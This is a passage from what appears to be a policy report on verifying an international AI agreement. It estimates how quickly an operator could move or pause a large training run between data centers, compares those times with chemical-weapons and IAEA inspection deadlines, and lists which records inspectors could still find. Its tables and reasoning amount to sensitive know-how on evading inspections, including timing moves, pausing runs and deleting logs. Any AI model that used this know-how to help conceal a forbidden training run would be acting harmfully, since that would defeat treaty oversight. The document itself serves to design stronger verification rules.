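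A run may already use a second site before anyone decides to move it, as Google's Gemini runs did. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google was linking four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and one about 50 miles away, with software that lets them train one model synchronously. If such a run has to leave one building, the operator may only need to shut down the part running there.

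Google used data parallelism to train Gemini, with a full copy of the model in each group of TPUs. If every site has at least one full copy, the remaining sites already hold the current weights when one leaves. They can continue with a larger share of each batch, without transferring a checkpoint between sites. But if the operator has divided the optimizer state among the sites to save memory, the departing site has to send its share to the others before it leaves, or they have to recover it from a checkpoint.

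The run would again slow down. If it used all of both Fairwater sites, Atlanta would still provide 63% of the computing power without Wisconsin, and a run with 30 days left would take 47 days. The sites don't need to be equal for this to work. Patel and colleagues give an example in which a campus with three quarters as many GPUs as its partner processes about three quarters as much data per step.

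*CrossPipe* and the 2026 scheduler can instead split a model's layers across regions. No region then has a full copy, so losing one stops the whole run. Before leaving a region, the operator has to send its layers and their optimizer state to another site with enough memory. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4 TB training state were split evenly over four regions, the operator would have to move 5.6 TB, which takes about 7.5 minutes at 100 Gbps. The accelerators in the other regions would be idle during the transfer.

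#### Methods that synchronize rarely

Distant sites can also work more independently. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then exchange their total changes to the model, average them and start the next round from a common version. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round.

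These methods suit a run that has to abandon a site. In the original DiLoCo experiments, the model still learned well when the number of participating groups changed during training. If a site leaves without warning, the run loses only that site's work since the last exchange. With 500 steps of 20 seconds each between exchanges, that is at most 2.8 hours of work. With warning, the site could make a final exchange early and save most of it. However, the original experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than K3. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading models still synchronized at every step, though they expected this to change.

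For the very largest runs, dropping a site may be the only option. The hypothetical run that Epoch AI compared with Grok 4 would use about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs, equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s, or seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. No existing site could receive it. But if twenty equal sites shared the work and each held a full copy of the model, dropping one would reduce the run's speed by only 5%.

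## How many hours pass between an inspection demand and access?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can have up to five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and having to let them inside. Up to two of those days can pass before the inspectors reach the edge of the site. These limits apply to a site the state has never reported and assume the inspectors give the shortest notice the treaty allows. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Wasil and colleagues use as a model for data center inspections, oversees the treaty.

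### The chemical weapons timetable

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, sets the deadlines. Most run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, the airport or port where they enter the country. The time a state has to move a training run therefore also includes the notice it receives before they arrive.

The OPCW's Director-General has to tell the inspected state where the site is at least 12 hours before the team plans to arrive. After the team lands, the state has 36 hours to bring it to the perimeter, the agreed boundary of the inspection area. It has 108 hours from the landing to give access inside the boundary that the requesting state asked for. With the minimum notice, this gives

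12 + 36 = 48 hours from notice to perimeter, and

12 + 108 = 120 hours from notice to access inside.

The deadlines are shorter for declared facilities, which the state has already reported under the treaty. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. At most types of declared facility, it can enter after a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan, which together may take at most three hours. That makes 39 hours from notice to access, about a third of the time for an undeclared site. Changing the requested perimeter can raise the total for a declared facility to 51 hours, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin for American companies.

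The 12 hours are a minimum, which protects the inspected state from surprise, while the 24, 36 and 108 hours are maximums, which stop it from stalling. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", so a state with nothing to hide could grant access well before the deadline. The Director-General could also give more than 12 hours' notice, so the total could exceed 120 hours.

### What fills the time

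Some of the time goes to checking whether the request is reasonable. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state sends its request to the Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Council members (31 votes) decide to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

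The Council's review need not delay the inspection, because the OPCW prepares for it while the Council deliberates. Article IX does not require the Director-General to wait for the Council's decision before notifying the inspected state, so the Council's 12 hours and the 12 hours' notice could overlap. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes them as consecutive, which would put at least 24 hours between the request and the inspectors' arrival in the country.

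The inspectors then have to travel. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) warns that missing paperwork could seriously slow their response. By the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 member states had issued or promised two-year visas for inspectors, or did not require visas. Another 29 had issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer. Fifty-one states had not named a point of entry. About half had neither given the OPCW a standing clearance number for special flights nor explained how to get one quickly.

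Inspectors could also lose some of their surprise if they have to ask the inspected state for visas or permission to land, because the state would then learn that they are coming before the formal notice arrives.

After the inspectors land, the two sides may have to negotiate the perimeter. The requesting state's proposed boundary must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the landing to propose an alternative, which must contain the whole requested area. The inspected state can therefore keep inspectors farther away, but it can't leave out a building they have asked to see.

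If the two sides still disagree after those 24 hours, the state must take the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of the team's landing. Negotiations can continue there for another 72 hours, after which the alternative perimeter becomes final. These two periods add up to the 108-hour deadline for access, so the deadline allows for the longest possible dispute about the perimeter. But the state has the full 108 hours to give access to an undeclared site even if nobody disputes anything.

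In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden expects negotiations over the perimeter to be among the hardest parts of an inspection. He was a law student when he wrote the article, but he draws on practice inspections and interviews with arms control experts. A state could propose such a large area that the inspectors would have too many buildings to search. He suggests preparing several perimeters in advance so that the team can offer an alternative immediately.

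An innocent state can legitimately use some of this time to prepare for managed access, which lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during the inspection. British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that inspectors could have some form of access to every building, however sensitive, but only with careful preparation.

### An inspection hour by hour

The British findings appear in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a workshop report edited by Tucker (2002). At the workshop, 28 experts from eight countries discussed a fictional case in which the United States suspects an undeclared chemical complex in an invented country. The case gives a clock time for each event. The last column below is calculated from those times, assuming they are all in the same time zone.

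| Date and time | Event | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 7:45 a.m. | The United States hands over its request | About 20 hours before |
| 2 July, 4:00 a.m. | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site it is | 0 |
| 2 July, 5:00 p.m. | An advance team of four lands | 13 |
| 3 July, 9:00 a.m. | The state proposes a larger perimeter | 29 |
| 3 July, 9:00 p.m. | The state finishes checking equipment and agrees to a perimeter | 41 |
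| 4 July, 2:00 a.m. | The team reaches the area of the site | 46 |
| 4 July, 5:00 a.m. | The briefing ends | 49 |
| 7 July, 5:00 a.m. | Inspectors go inside | 121 |

The advance team spent 28 of its first 33 hours in the country waiting at the point of entry and five on the road. The perimeter caused little of this delay, because OPCW headquarters accepted the state's proposal within an hour, apart from one change. But the state refused to let the advance team leave until the other 26 inspectors had landed and the state had examined their equipment. They were on later flights because each of the two airlines had only ten free seats and no charter was available. The negotiations lasted four hours longer than the treaty allows at the point of entry, but the team still reached the area of the site within the 36-hour limit.

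By 5:00 a.m. on 4 July, the inspectors were at the site, and the two sides had agreed on the perimeter and finished the briefing. The state then used the rest of its 108 hours and kept the inspectors outside for three more days, the longest wait in the process. Once the advance team had landed, faster flights or easier negotiations would not have brought anyone inside sooner, because the state was entitled to wait until the deadline.

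Someone who worked at the US Defense Department wrote the case to give the experts problems to discuss. It is therefore evidence of what an uncooperative state could do while keeping to most of the rules, but weak evidence of how long a typical inspection would take.

### Warning before the formal notice

A state may suspect that an inspection is coming well before it receives the notice. The first request has to name the state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until the Director-General needs it for the notice, as the United States did in Tucker's case. But the Council's members still knew for about 20 hours before the notice that the request concerned a chemical complex of roughly 700 acres in a particular country, and one of them could have passed this on. If the accused state has a seat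 on the Council, it receives the request immediately.

In a country with many chemical plants, a description of the site's size and type may not identify it. The same description would reveal more about a very large data center, because so few exist. If an AI agreement copied this procedure, a request about one of the largest data centers could identify it before the 12 hours began.

Consultations could give a much longer warning. Article IX encourages states to resolve their doubts by asking each other for explanations first, and a state has up to ten days to answer. The treaty explicitly preserves the right to request a challenge inspection. But China, Iran and Russia have argued, according to Greengarden, that a state must exhaust all consultation procedures before requesting one. If their interpretation prevailed, the suspected state would usually know of the accusation days or weeks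 before inspectors arrived.

Consultations can also alert the company that runs the site. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the current US rules, a company has five working days to answer an official request for information about a suspected violation, and the bureau contacts the company before sending the request. A company that was breaking the rules would then have at least a week to act, possibly before the challenge inspection had started.

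But if the requesting state skips consultations, the company may learn of the inspection later than its government does. The OPCW gives its 12 hours' notice to the US government, which decides when to tell the owner and operator. Once told, they have four hours to say whether they consent. If they refuse, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, and the rules set no time limit for this. The treaty allows for a warrant step because it lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches.

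The difference between a government's notice and a company's notice could matter for AI, because private companies own most of the large data centers named earlier. A government unaware of a forbidden training run could wait to tell the company until shortly before inspectors reached the site. If the government had ordered the run, it would tell the operator at once. A verifier worried about state violations should therefore count from the government's notice, or from the inspection request if word might leak.

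### Has a challenge inspection ever taken place?

According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. The hours in the timetable for these inspections are therefore legal limits that no real inspection has tested.

Several countries have held practice inspections, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tucker notes that the teams in these exercises had only about ten people, while a large military or industrial site might need many more. The hosts had also volunteered, so the exercises are weak evidence about how quickly inspectors could enter a site that a government wanted to keep closed.

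The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never requested an inspection there. Tucker writes that a state might hold back for political reasons, to protect intelligence sources, or for fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. In recent years, member states have instead asked the OPCW to investigate concerns through special missions, in Syria and elsewhere.

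An OPCW mission in Syria suggests how much longer access can take in practice. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW notified the Syrian government that inspectors would visit the Barzah research center ten days later. Two days before the inspectors were due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns. They visited on 25 February, 37 days after the notice. Greengarden points out that this was long enough to remove or hide evidence, although there is no proof that Syria did so.

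In April 2018, the OPCW sent a fact-finding team to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma. The team could not enter the town until almost a week after arriving in Syria, because of explosives, other security risks and a hostile crowd. This delay exceeded the 108 hours a challenge inspection would have allowed.

Neither mission was a challenge inspection, and Syria was at war, so these delays can't be taken as typical. They are still a reason not to treat 120 hours as the longest inspectors could wait. A treaty deadline makes further delay a violation but doesn't guarantee access.

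### Shorter notice for nuclear inspections

The IAEA can demand access at shorter notice in states that have adopted its Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends their ordinary nuclear inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting a location outside a state's declared sites. For certain inspections at declared nuclear facilities, two hours are enough, and in exceptional circumstances the agency may give less. The two-hour rule applies when inspectors already visiting a site ask to see another part of it.

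Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the 24 hours' notice for nuclear inspections runs until the team arrives at the location, so it includes any journey from the airport. The 12 hours' notice under the chemical weapons treaty does not include that journey. A state could have as little as 24 hours before nuclear inspectors reached an undeclared site, compared with up to 48 hours for chemical weapons inspectors.

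The IAEA's 24 hours' notice is a minimum, while the 48 hours for a chemical weapons team is a maximum and could be shorter if the inspected state cooperated, so comparing them requires care. The lowest figures are still useful to someone designing a rule because they indicate how little warning states have been willing to accept.

Short-notice inspections work only if inspectors can enter the country in time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a streamlined process under the Additional Protocol that gives inspectors multiple-entry credentials within a month, so they don't have to alert the state by applying for entry each time.

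Travel time can also depend on where a state lets inspectors land. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, each state would have to choose its points of entry so that inspectors could reach any possible inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. This rule limits only travel inside the country, not how much warning the state would get before inspectors landed.

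The table compares the two sets of rules in force. Under both, the state learns from the notice that inspectors are coming and which site they want to see.

| Inspection | Minimum notice | Arrival at the site | Access inside | Time from notice to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, undeclared site | 12 hours before landing | Within 36 hours of landing | Within 108 hours of landing | Up to 120 hours with minimum notice |
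| Chemical weapons, most declared facilities | 12 hours before landing | Within 24 hours of landing, or 36 if the perimeter changes | Within 27 hours of landing, or 39 if the perimeter changes | Up to 39 or 51 hours with minimum notice |
| Additional Protocol, undeclared location | 24 hours before arrival at the location | When the notice expires | On arrival | 24 hours or more |
| Additional Protocol, during a visit to a declared facility | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | Inspectors are already there | When the notice expires | About 2 hours or more |

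The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to all 193 of its members, while the Additional Protocol applies only to states that have brought it into force. The table leaves out the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, New START on long-range nuclear weapons, the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the UN inspections in Iraq, all with their own timetables.

### Which timetable would an AI agreement use?

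No AI agreement in force appears to provide for inspections, so data centers have no treaty notice period. If negotiators copied an existing inspection rule, the notice period would vary widely depending on which rule they chose and whether the site was on a register.

| Rule applied to a data center | Time from notice to access |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons rule, unregistered site | Up to 120 hours |
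| Chemical weapons rule, registered site | Up to 39 hours, or 51 if the perimeter changes |
| Additional Protocol rule, inspectors not yet at the site | 24 hours or more |
| Additional Protocol rule, inspectors already at the site | About 2 hours or more |

These figures use the same minimum notice as the treaties. Under the chemical weapons rules, a register of data centers could move a site from the 120-hour limit to the 39-hour limit. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track chips from the factory would help build such a register. The shorter limit would apply only if states agreed in advance to treat registered data centers like declared chemical facilities, including by limiting the length of the briefing.

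The two-hour rule would suit an agreement that kept inspectors at the largest data centers permanently, but it would do little for sites that inspectors had to travel to. For those sites, negotiators could shorten the wait by arranging visas, flight clearances and points of entry in advance, and by setting a limit below 108 hours for access after landing.

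## How long does a whole move take, and does it beat the inspectors?

A developer that had prepared a second site could probably move a run the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in about an hour. If it first had to clear other jobs from the receiving site, the move would take about half a day. Moving a larger model over a slow link would take about 32 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to 120 hours to let inspectors into an undeclared site, so all three moves would finish within that limit. Moving to an unprepared site with another maker's chips would take weeks, and inspectors would usually get in before the move was finished.

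These totals are estimates built from separately measured parts. No developer appears to have published a timed account of moving a large run from one data center to another.

### Runs that have moved

The closest documented case is from 2025, when Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford University, changed chips partway through training a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Marin, the run began on four groups of Google's v5p TPUs, which Google could take back at any time. It dropped to three groups at step 18,500, when spare capacity was running out. At step 21,010 it moved to a reserved group of older v4 chips and stayed there until the end, at step 192,000.

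Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that the older chips needed only a slight change to a memory-saving setting. One researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects. Neither account gives details on how long the switch took or where the two groups of chips were. The training state was also small, about 0.45 TB at 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly one sixtieth of K3's. The case is good evidence that a tiny team can change chips during a run, but it doesn't help estimate how long a move takes.

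Moves have been timed only for much smaller jobs. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs AI jobs on spot machines, which are spare cloud machines that the provider rents out cheaply and can reclaim. When machines become unavailable in one region, or cheaper in another, the system moves the job and its checkpoint. A job that fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs takes 5 to 10 minutes to start, and moving it may require copying about 500 GB.

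The tests of Microsoft's Singularity also used small models, and Shukla and colleagues don't say whether the machines were in different regions. In the largest move, the system uploaded about 175 GB to remote storage and downloaded it again in 98 seconds, or about 3.6 GB per second counting both directions. At that rate, uploading and downloading K3's 28 TB would take 4.4 hours. A large run would probably move faster, because the test used only four servers and a large cluster could split the transfer among thousands.

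### Four estimates

Each estimate uses the version of the formula in which preparation runs alongside copying:

relocation time = decision + max(preparation, final save + transfer) + restart

The sizes, link speeds, restart times and preparation times come from the measurements and calculations above, but the decision times are judgments. The low column assumes that everything goes well and the high column that everything goes badly, so the true figure is less likely to be near either end than near the middle.

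In the three columns, K3's checkpoint is 22.4, 28 or 39.2 TB, and the 10-trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is 80, 100 or 140 TB. Storage runs at 75 GB per second in the high column and 150 GB per second in the other two.

#### A prepared site with a fast link

The K3-sized run moves over a 1 Tbps link. The receiving site already has the data and software, and the jobs running there can be interrupted.

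| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Preparation (clearing other jobs) | 0 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Final save and transfer | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Restart | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| **Total** | **20 minutes** | **1.1 hours** | **3.6 hours** |

The decision is the longest step in the middle and high columns. Saving and copying 28 TB takes eight minutes. In the middle column this finishes before the site is cleared, so a faster link would not shorten the total there.

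Commercial practice suggests that clearing can be quick. Together AI, a cloud company, gives jobs on reclaimable machines at most five minutes to save their work and exit (*Preemptible compute*). That limit applies to each machine, but clearing a whole site also means checking that all the machines are free and working, so the high value for clearing is an hour. Google Cloud reports that recovery from a checkpoint can take up to 30 minutes on large clusters, which is close to the high value for the restart.

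#### A working site that has to clear other jobs

In this case, the same run moves over a 100 Gbps link to another site with the same owner. That site has the right type of chips, but they are busy, and nobody has decided in advance which jobs to stop.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Preparation | 2 hours | 10 hours | 48 hours |
| Final save and transfer | 0.6 hours | 0.9 hours | 2 hours |
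| Restart | 0.3 hours | 0.6 hours | 8 hours |
| **Total** | **2.8 hours** | **12.6 hours** | **68 hours** |

Preparation takes up most of the total time in every column. Its middle value of 10 hours is the weakest number in the table, because it is simply about five times the low value and a fifth of the high one. Standby machines would not let the owner skip this work, because operators keep them for repairs and have far too few. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as backup.

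The high column also assumes poor storage settings, which limit the transfer to 47 Gbps, and a first full-scale start as slow as Solar Open's. Even then, the transfer takes less than two of the 68 hours.

#### A larger model over a slow link

The third estimate is for a 10-trillion-parameter run moved over a 10 Gbps link with nothing copied in advance. The receiving site is otherwise like the working site above. Before it can start, it needs the checkpoint, the software image and a day's supply of training data, which is about 2.2 TB for text. The high column adds 25 TB of images and video, one day's share of the 1,500 TB collection in the earlier example if the run uses it evenly over 60 days.

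| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Preparation | 2 hours | 10 hours | 48 hours |
| Final save and transfer | 20.5 hours | 29.7 hours | 48.8 hours |
| Restart | 0.3 hours | 0.6 hours | 8 hours |
| **Total** | **21.3 hours** | **32.3 hours** | **68.8 hours** |

Tomei and colleagues found that transfer took the most time in the moves they modeled. This is the only one of the four cases here where that is true, and in the high column preparation takes almost as long.

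An operator could shorten these times by moving the checkpoint by road. Carrying it 300 km takes about 4.6 hours, so the total would fall to 12.6 hours, the same as for the working site. The slow link would limit the move only if the sites were too far apart to drive between or nobody had suitable storage drives.

#### An unprepared site with different chips

In the last case, the K3-sized run has to move to a site that the operator has never used and that uses another maker's chips. The move now takes days.

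| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Under 0.1 days | 1 day | 7 days |
| Finding, renting and testing accelerators | 3 days | 10 days | 28 days |
| Adapting the training software | 1 day | 14 days | 42 days |
| Final save and transfer | Under 0.1 days, alongside the work above | Same | Same |
| Restart | Under 0.1 days | 0.5 days | 3 days |
| **Total** | **4 days** | **25.5 days** | **80 days** |

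The table adds the two kinds of preparation together because engineers can't fully test the software until they have the chips. Almost all of these numbers are judgments. The wait of several days to get accelerators has some support, because Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which one cloud region had no spot machines for up to 72 hours. A small job can usually go to another region, since at almost any moment at least one of the 13 regions Li and colleagues monitored had room for a job on 16 GPUs, but a run that needs 100,000 GPUs has far fewer options.

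Adapting the software is usually the longest step, but it could be short for a developer that had planned for it. Marin used software called Levanter, and Levanter's *Switching Hardware Mid-Training Run* explains how to switch between GPUs and TPUs during a run and keep the optimizer state. Marin also has a single queue for both kinds of chip. According to its *Training on Cloud GPUs*, Marin can send a job to Google's TPUs or to Nvidia GPUs at two sites run by another company, CoreWeave, although users have to change some settings for GPUs. A developer that worked this way at full scale would be in the first or second case, whoever made the chips.

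Without that experience, a team may start the run on time at the new site but find it too slow to be of much use. When the Cambrian research team adapted an existing program to TPUs, training began, but each step took minutes instead of seconds. Cambrian's *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* attributes this to the number of images varying from batch to batch. The TPU software compiles a program for data of one exact shape, so it had to recompile whenever the shape changed. Under the definition used here, such a run counts as moved once it takes its first useful step, even though it is hardly making progress.

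### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Change | Prepared site | Working site | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 hours | 12.6 hours | 32.3 hours |
| Decision takes 5 minutes | 0.7 hours | 10.7 hours | 30.4 hours |
| Checkpoint half as large | 1.1 hours | 12.6 hours | 17.8 hours |
| Link ten times as fast | 1.1 hours | 12.6 hours | 12.6 hours |
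| Receiving site already prepared | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 31.7 hours |
| First start takes 8 hours | 8.8 hours | 20 hours | 39.7 hours |

A bad first start has the largest effect on the move to the prepared site, making it eight times as long. Preparation has the largest effect for the working site, and bandwidth for the slow link. In the case with different chips, moving to a site with matching chips instead would cut the middle estimate of the total time from 25.5 days to 11.5.

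Outsiders can estimate checkpoint size better than any other input, but it only matters on a slow link. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, using Muon instead of Adam reduces the checkpoint from 140 to 100 TB and saves 11.5 hours at 10 Gbps. For K3 at 1 Tbps, the same change saves about two minutes.

An operator could shorten the transfer further by sending only the 2-byte weights, but the restart would then be inexact. For the larger model, the weights come to 20 TB, which takes about six hours to send at 10 Gbps, so preparation would again be the longest step. Marin's run gives a rough idea of how much progress an inexact restart loses. When the run became unstable, the team restarted from the saved weights with a modified design, and the model returned to its earlier level after about 10 billion tokens, or some 300 steps. The new design caused part of that setback, so the figure doesn't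 apply directly to a move, but it suggests a loss of hours rather than weeks.

Money isn't a serious constraint on the transfer. Li and colleagues report that cloud companies charge $0.02 to $0.14 per gigabyte for data leaving a region, so sending 100 TB costs between $2,000 and $14,000.

Preparation of the receiving site accounts for most of the difference between a move that takes an hour and one that takes weeks. It is also the hardest factor for an outsider to observe. A verifier can look up a model's size or estimate a link's capacity, but can't easily tell whether an operator has rehearsed a move.

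### The moves against the notice periods

The five notice periods in the grid correspond to existing inspection rules:

- 2 hours: nuclear inspectors who are already visiting a declared facility.
- 12 hours: the minimum warning before chemical weapons inspectors land in the country.
- 24 hours: the minimum warning before nuclear inspectors reach an undeclared location.
- 48 hours: the latest arrival of chemical weapons inspectors at the perimeter of an undeclared site, with minimum notice.
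- 120 hours: their latest entry.

"Move first" means even the high estimate of the move time is shorter than the notice, and "inspectors first" means even the low estimate is longer. All other cases are close, and the cell shows who is ahead at the middle values.

| Case | Relocation time (middle) | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared site, fast link | 0.3–3.6 hours (1.1) | Close, move ahead | Move first | Move first | Move first | Move first |
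| Working site, 100 Gbps | 2.8–68 hours (12.6) | Inspectors first | Close, inspectors ahead | Close, move ahead | Close, move ahead | Move first |
| Larger model, 10 Gbps | 21–69 hours (32) | Inspectors first | Inspectors first | Close, inspectors ahead | Close, move ahead | Move first |
| Unprepared site, different chips | 4–80 days (25.5) | Inspectors first | Inspectors first | Inspectors first | Inspectors first | Close, inspectors ahead |

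With 120 hours, an operator can make almost any mistake and still finish the move in time, unless it chose a site with the wrong chips. With 12 to 48 hours, the result depends on preparation, and the ranges are too wide to predict it for a particular company. Only the two-hour rule is short enough to stop a move to a working site, and even that may not stop a move to a prepared one. Registering a data center under the chemical weapons rules would lower the limit to 39 hours, but every mark in the grid would be the same as at 48 hours.

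The grid assumes that the operator hears of the inspection when the formal notice arrives. An earlier leak would give the operator more time to move the run. In the fictional inspection that Tucker's experts discussed, the request went out about 20 hours before the notice. With that much extra time, the move of the larger model over the slow link would also finish before inspectors arrived on 24 hours' notice. A company acting without its government's knowledge might hear later and have less time.

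### Stopping is much faster than moving

To stop a run, the source site only has to save its state and shut the program down, which takes about four minutes for K3 at the middle values and about ten at the high ones. Its accelerators can be idle within minutes of the order in all four cases, including the one where the new site needs weeks of work.

| Event | Prepared site | Working site | Slow link | Different chips |
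|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source site can stop, after the order | Minutes | Minutes | Under 15 minutes | Minutes |
| Run resumes elsewhere, counting the decision | 1.1 hours | 12.6 hours | 32.3 hours | 25.5 days |

The operator may not need to move the run. It could pause training, wait for the inspectors to leave, and resume in the same building from the checkpoint. Moving the run would let training continue during the inspection. "Inspectors first" in the grid therefore means that the violator loses training time, not that inspectors catch the run.

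Leaving GPUs idle during a move can be expensive. Lao and colleagues use Amazon's public prices to estimate that 16,000 GPUs cost $1.44 million a day. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs cost $9 million a day, so a run that stopped for 120 hours would waste about $45 million of computing. That would matter to a company, including a developer in a close race, who might care more about losing five days. A government that had decided to break a treaty would probably accept the expense and the delay.

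Under existing rules, switched-off machines would not in themselves count as a violation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists logging off computer systems among the steps a state may take to protect unrelated secrets. This hides little that inspectors need at a chemical plant, but they would visit a data center to inspect the computers, so negotiators could not simply copy that clause. Whether inspectors see a run in progress is a separate question from what they could learn from its logs and other traces after it stops.

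### Could approvals take longer than the copying?

The strongest reason to doubt the short totals is that people take longer to act than networks take to move the data. Engineers need approval to move a company's most expensive project, and the person who can give it may be asleep. Lawyers may want to know why the run is moving, and customers may lose service at the receiving site. Manual recoveries of the Solar Open run usually took hours, even though everyone involved wanted it running again.

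At the middle values, the estimates already give the decision more time than the copying in every case except the slow link. It is still worth asking how slow a decision would have to be to change the result. With the other steps at their middle values, a move beats a 48-hour notice if the decision takes less than

- 47 hours for the prepared site,
- 37 hours for the working site,
- about 18 hours for the larger model on the slow link.

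With 24 hours' notice, the first two limits fall to about 23 and 13 hours, and the slow link leaves no time. Approvals could therefore plausibly delay an unprepared company's move beyond a 24-hour notice period, but they are unlikely to delay anyone with suitable chips beyond 120 hours.

The objection is also weakest for the most deliberate violations. An operator that has prepared a second site to escape inspections has already made most of the decision and only has to order the move. Marin's switch to other chips shows that the technical work can need few people, at least for a small model. A verifier shouldn't count on bureaucracy to delay a government that is running the forbidden project itself.

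### What if the first attempt fails?

The restart times above mostly come from clusters that had already run the same job many times, but a new site may need several attempts. If each attempt independently had about a one-in-eight chance of success, the rate for Lablup's manual starts, an operator would need eight attempts on average. That would raise the prepared site's total from 1.1 to 3.4 hours at 20 minutes per attempt, and the working site's from 12.6 to about 17 hours at 35 minutes per attempt.

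These averages probably understate the delay, because the same fault tends to stop every attempt until someone finds it, as in the series of automatic retries that failed 30 times in a row. A realistic bad case is therefore a fault that takes a day or two to diagnose. A two-day fault would prevent even the prepared site from finishing the move within a 48-hour notice period, but not within a 120-hour one.

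Rehearsal removes much of this risk, and operators have ordinary reasons to rehearse. In a demonstration described on the Google Developers Blog, engineers deliberately stopped one worker in a training job, and the job recovered in less than about two minutes. That test stayed within one system and did not measure recovery at a second site. A company that wanted to survive the loss of a whole data center would have to test that too, and would end up with a site ready to receive the run.

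If the first attempt to move the run fails, the source site still has its checkpoint unless someone has deleted it. The operator can therefore try again or return to the original building after the inspection. The run loses several days but keeps the training it had already completed.

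## What would inspectors still find, and which rules would help?

After a training run has moved to another data center, inspectors would still find the chips it used, the site's electricity records and people who worked on the run. The chips and electricity records can show that the site was capable of a large run, but not what the site computed. Logs and saved files could show much more, but the operator can delete them. Rules that protect these records would therefore help more than rules that only bring inspectors to the site sooner.

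### What stays at the source site

The durations in the table are judgments, since companies differ in how long they keep records.

| What stays | What it could show | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | The most computation the site could have done | Years | The host, though a chip register would expose removals |
| Electricity meters and grid records | That the site worked hard for weeks, and a rough upper limit on the size of a run | Probably years, because utilities bill from them | The utility, unless the site generates its own power |
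| Cooling records | The same, as a check on the meter | Until the host deletes them | The host |
| Network logs | When data left, how much and where it went | Until someone deletes them | The host on a private network, partly the carrier on a rented one |
| Job logs | How many chips a job used and for how long | Until the host deletes them | The host |
| Checkpoints and training data | The model itself | Until the host deletes them | The host |
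| Staff | The run's purpose and size, and perhaps where it went | Years | Nobody fully, though the host can put pressure on them |

The electricity records are useful mainly for ruling things out. At 83 megawatts, the 100,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run the size of Grok 4 would use about

83 megawatts × 2,400 hours ≈ 199,000 megawatt-hours

over 100 days. A site with similar chips that used far less electricity cannot have done the whole run, though it could have done part of it. A site that used this much may have spent it all on serving customers. Wasil and colleagues think that accurate energy measurements could give a reasonable estimate of a site's total computation, but that coarse ones might reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to mislead the inspectors. They are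 more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then learn what known jobs look like on the meter.

The meter is more informative when inspectors can compare it with job logs. Suppose a site used 199,000 megawatt-hours, and a verifier reran samples of its declared work and concluded that this work used 120,000. The operator would have to explain the remaining 79,000, which would be enough for about 40% of a run the size of Grok 4. If a run spent 40 days at one site and 60 at another, each site's records would show only part of it, so the verifier would have to combine them.

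Electricity records can also help date a move. Power use falls at the original site when a large run stops and rises at the receiving site when the run resumes. A brief drop proves little, because faults stop the largest runs many times a day. It would be stronger evidence if a network log showed 28 TB leaving the site at about the same time and power use at a second site rose soon afterward.

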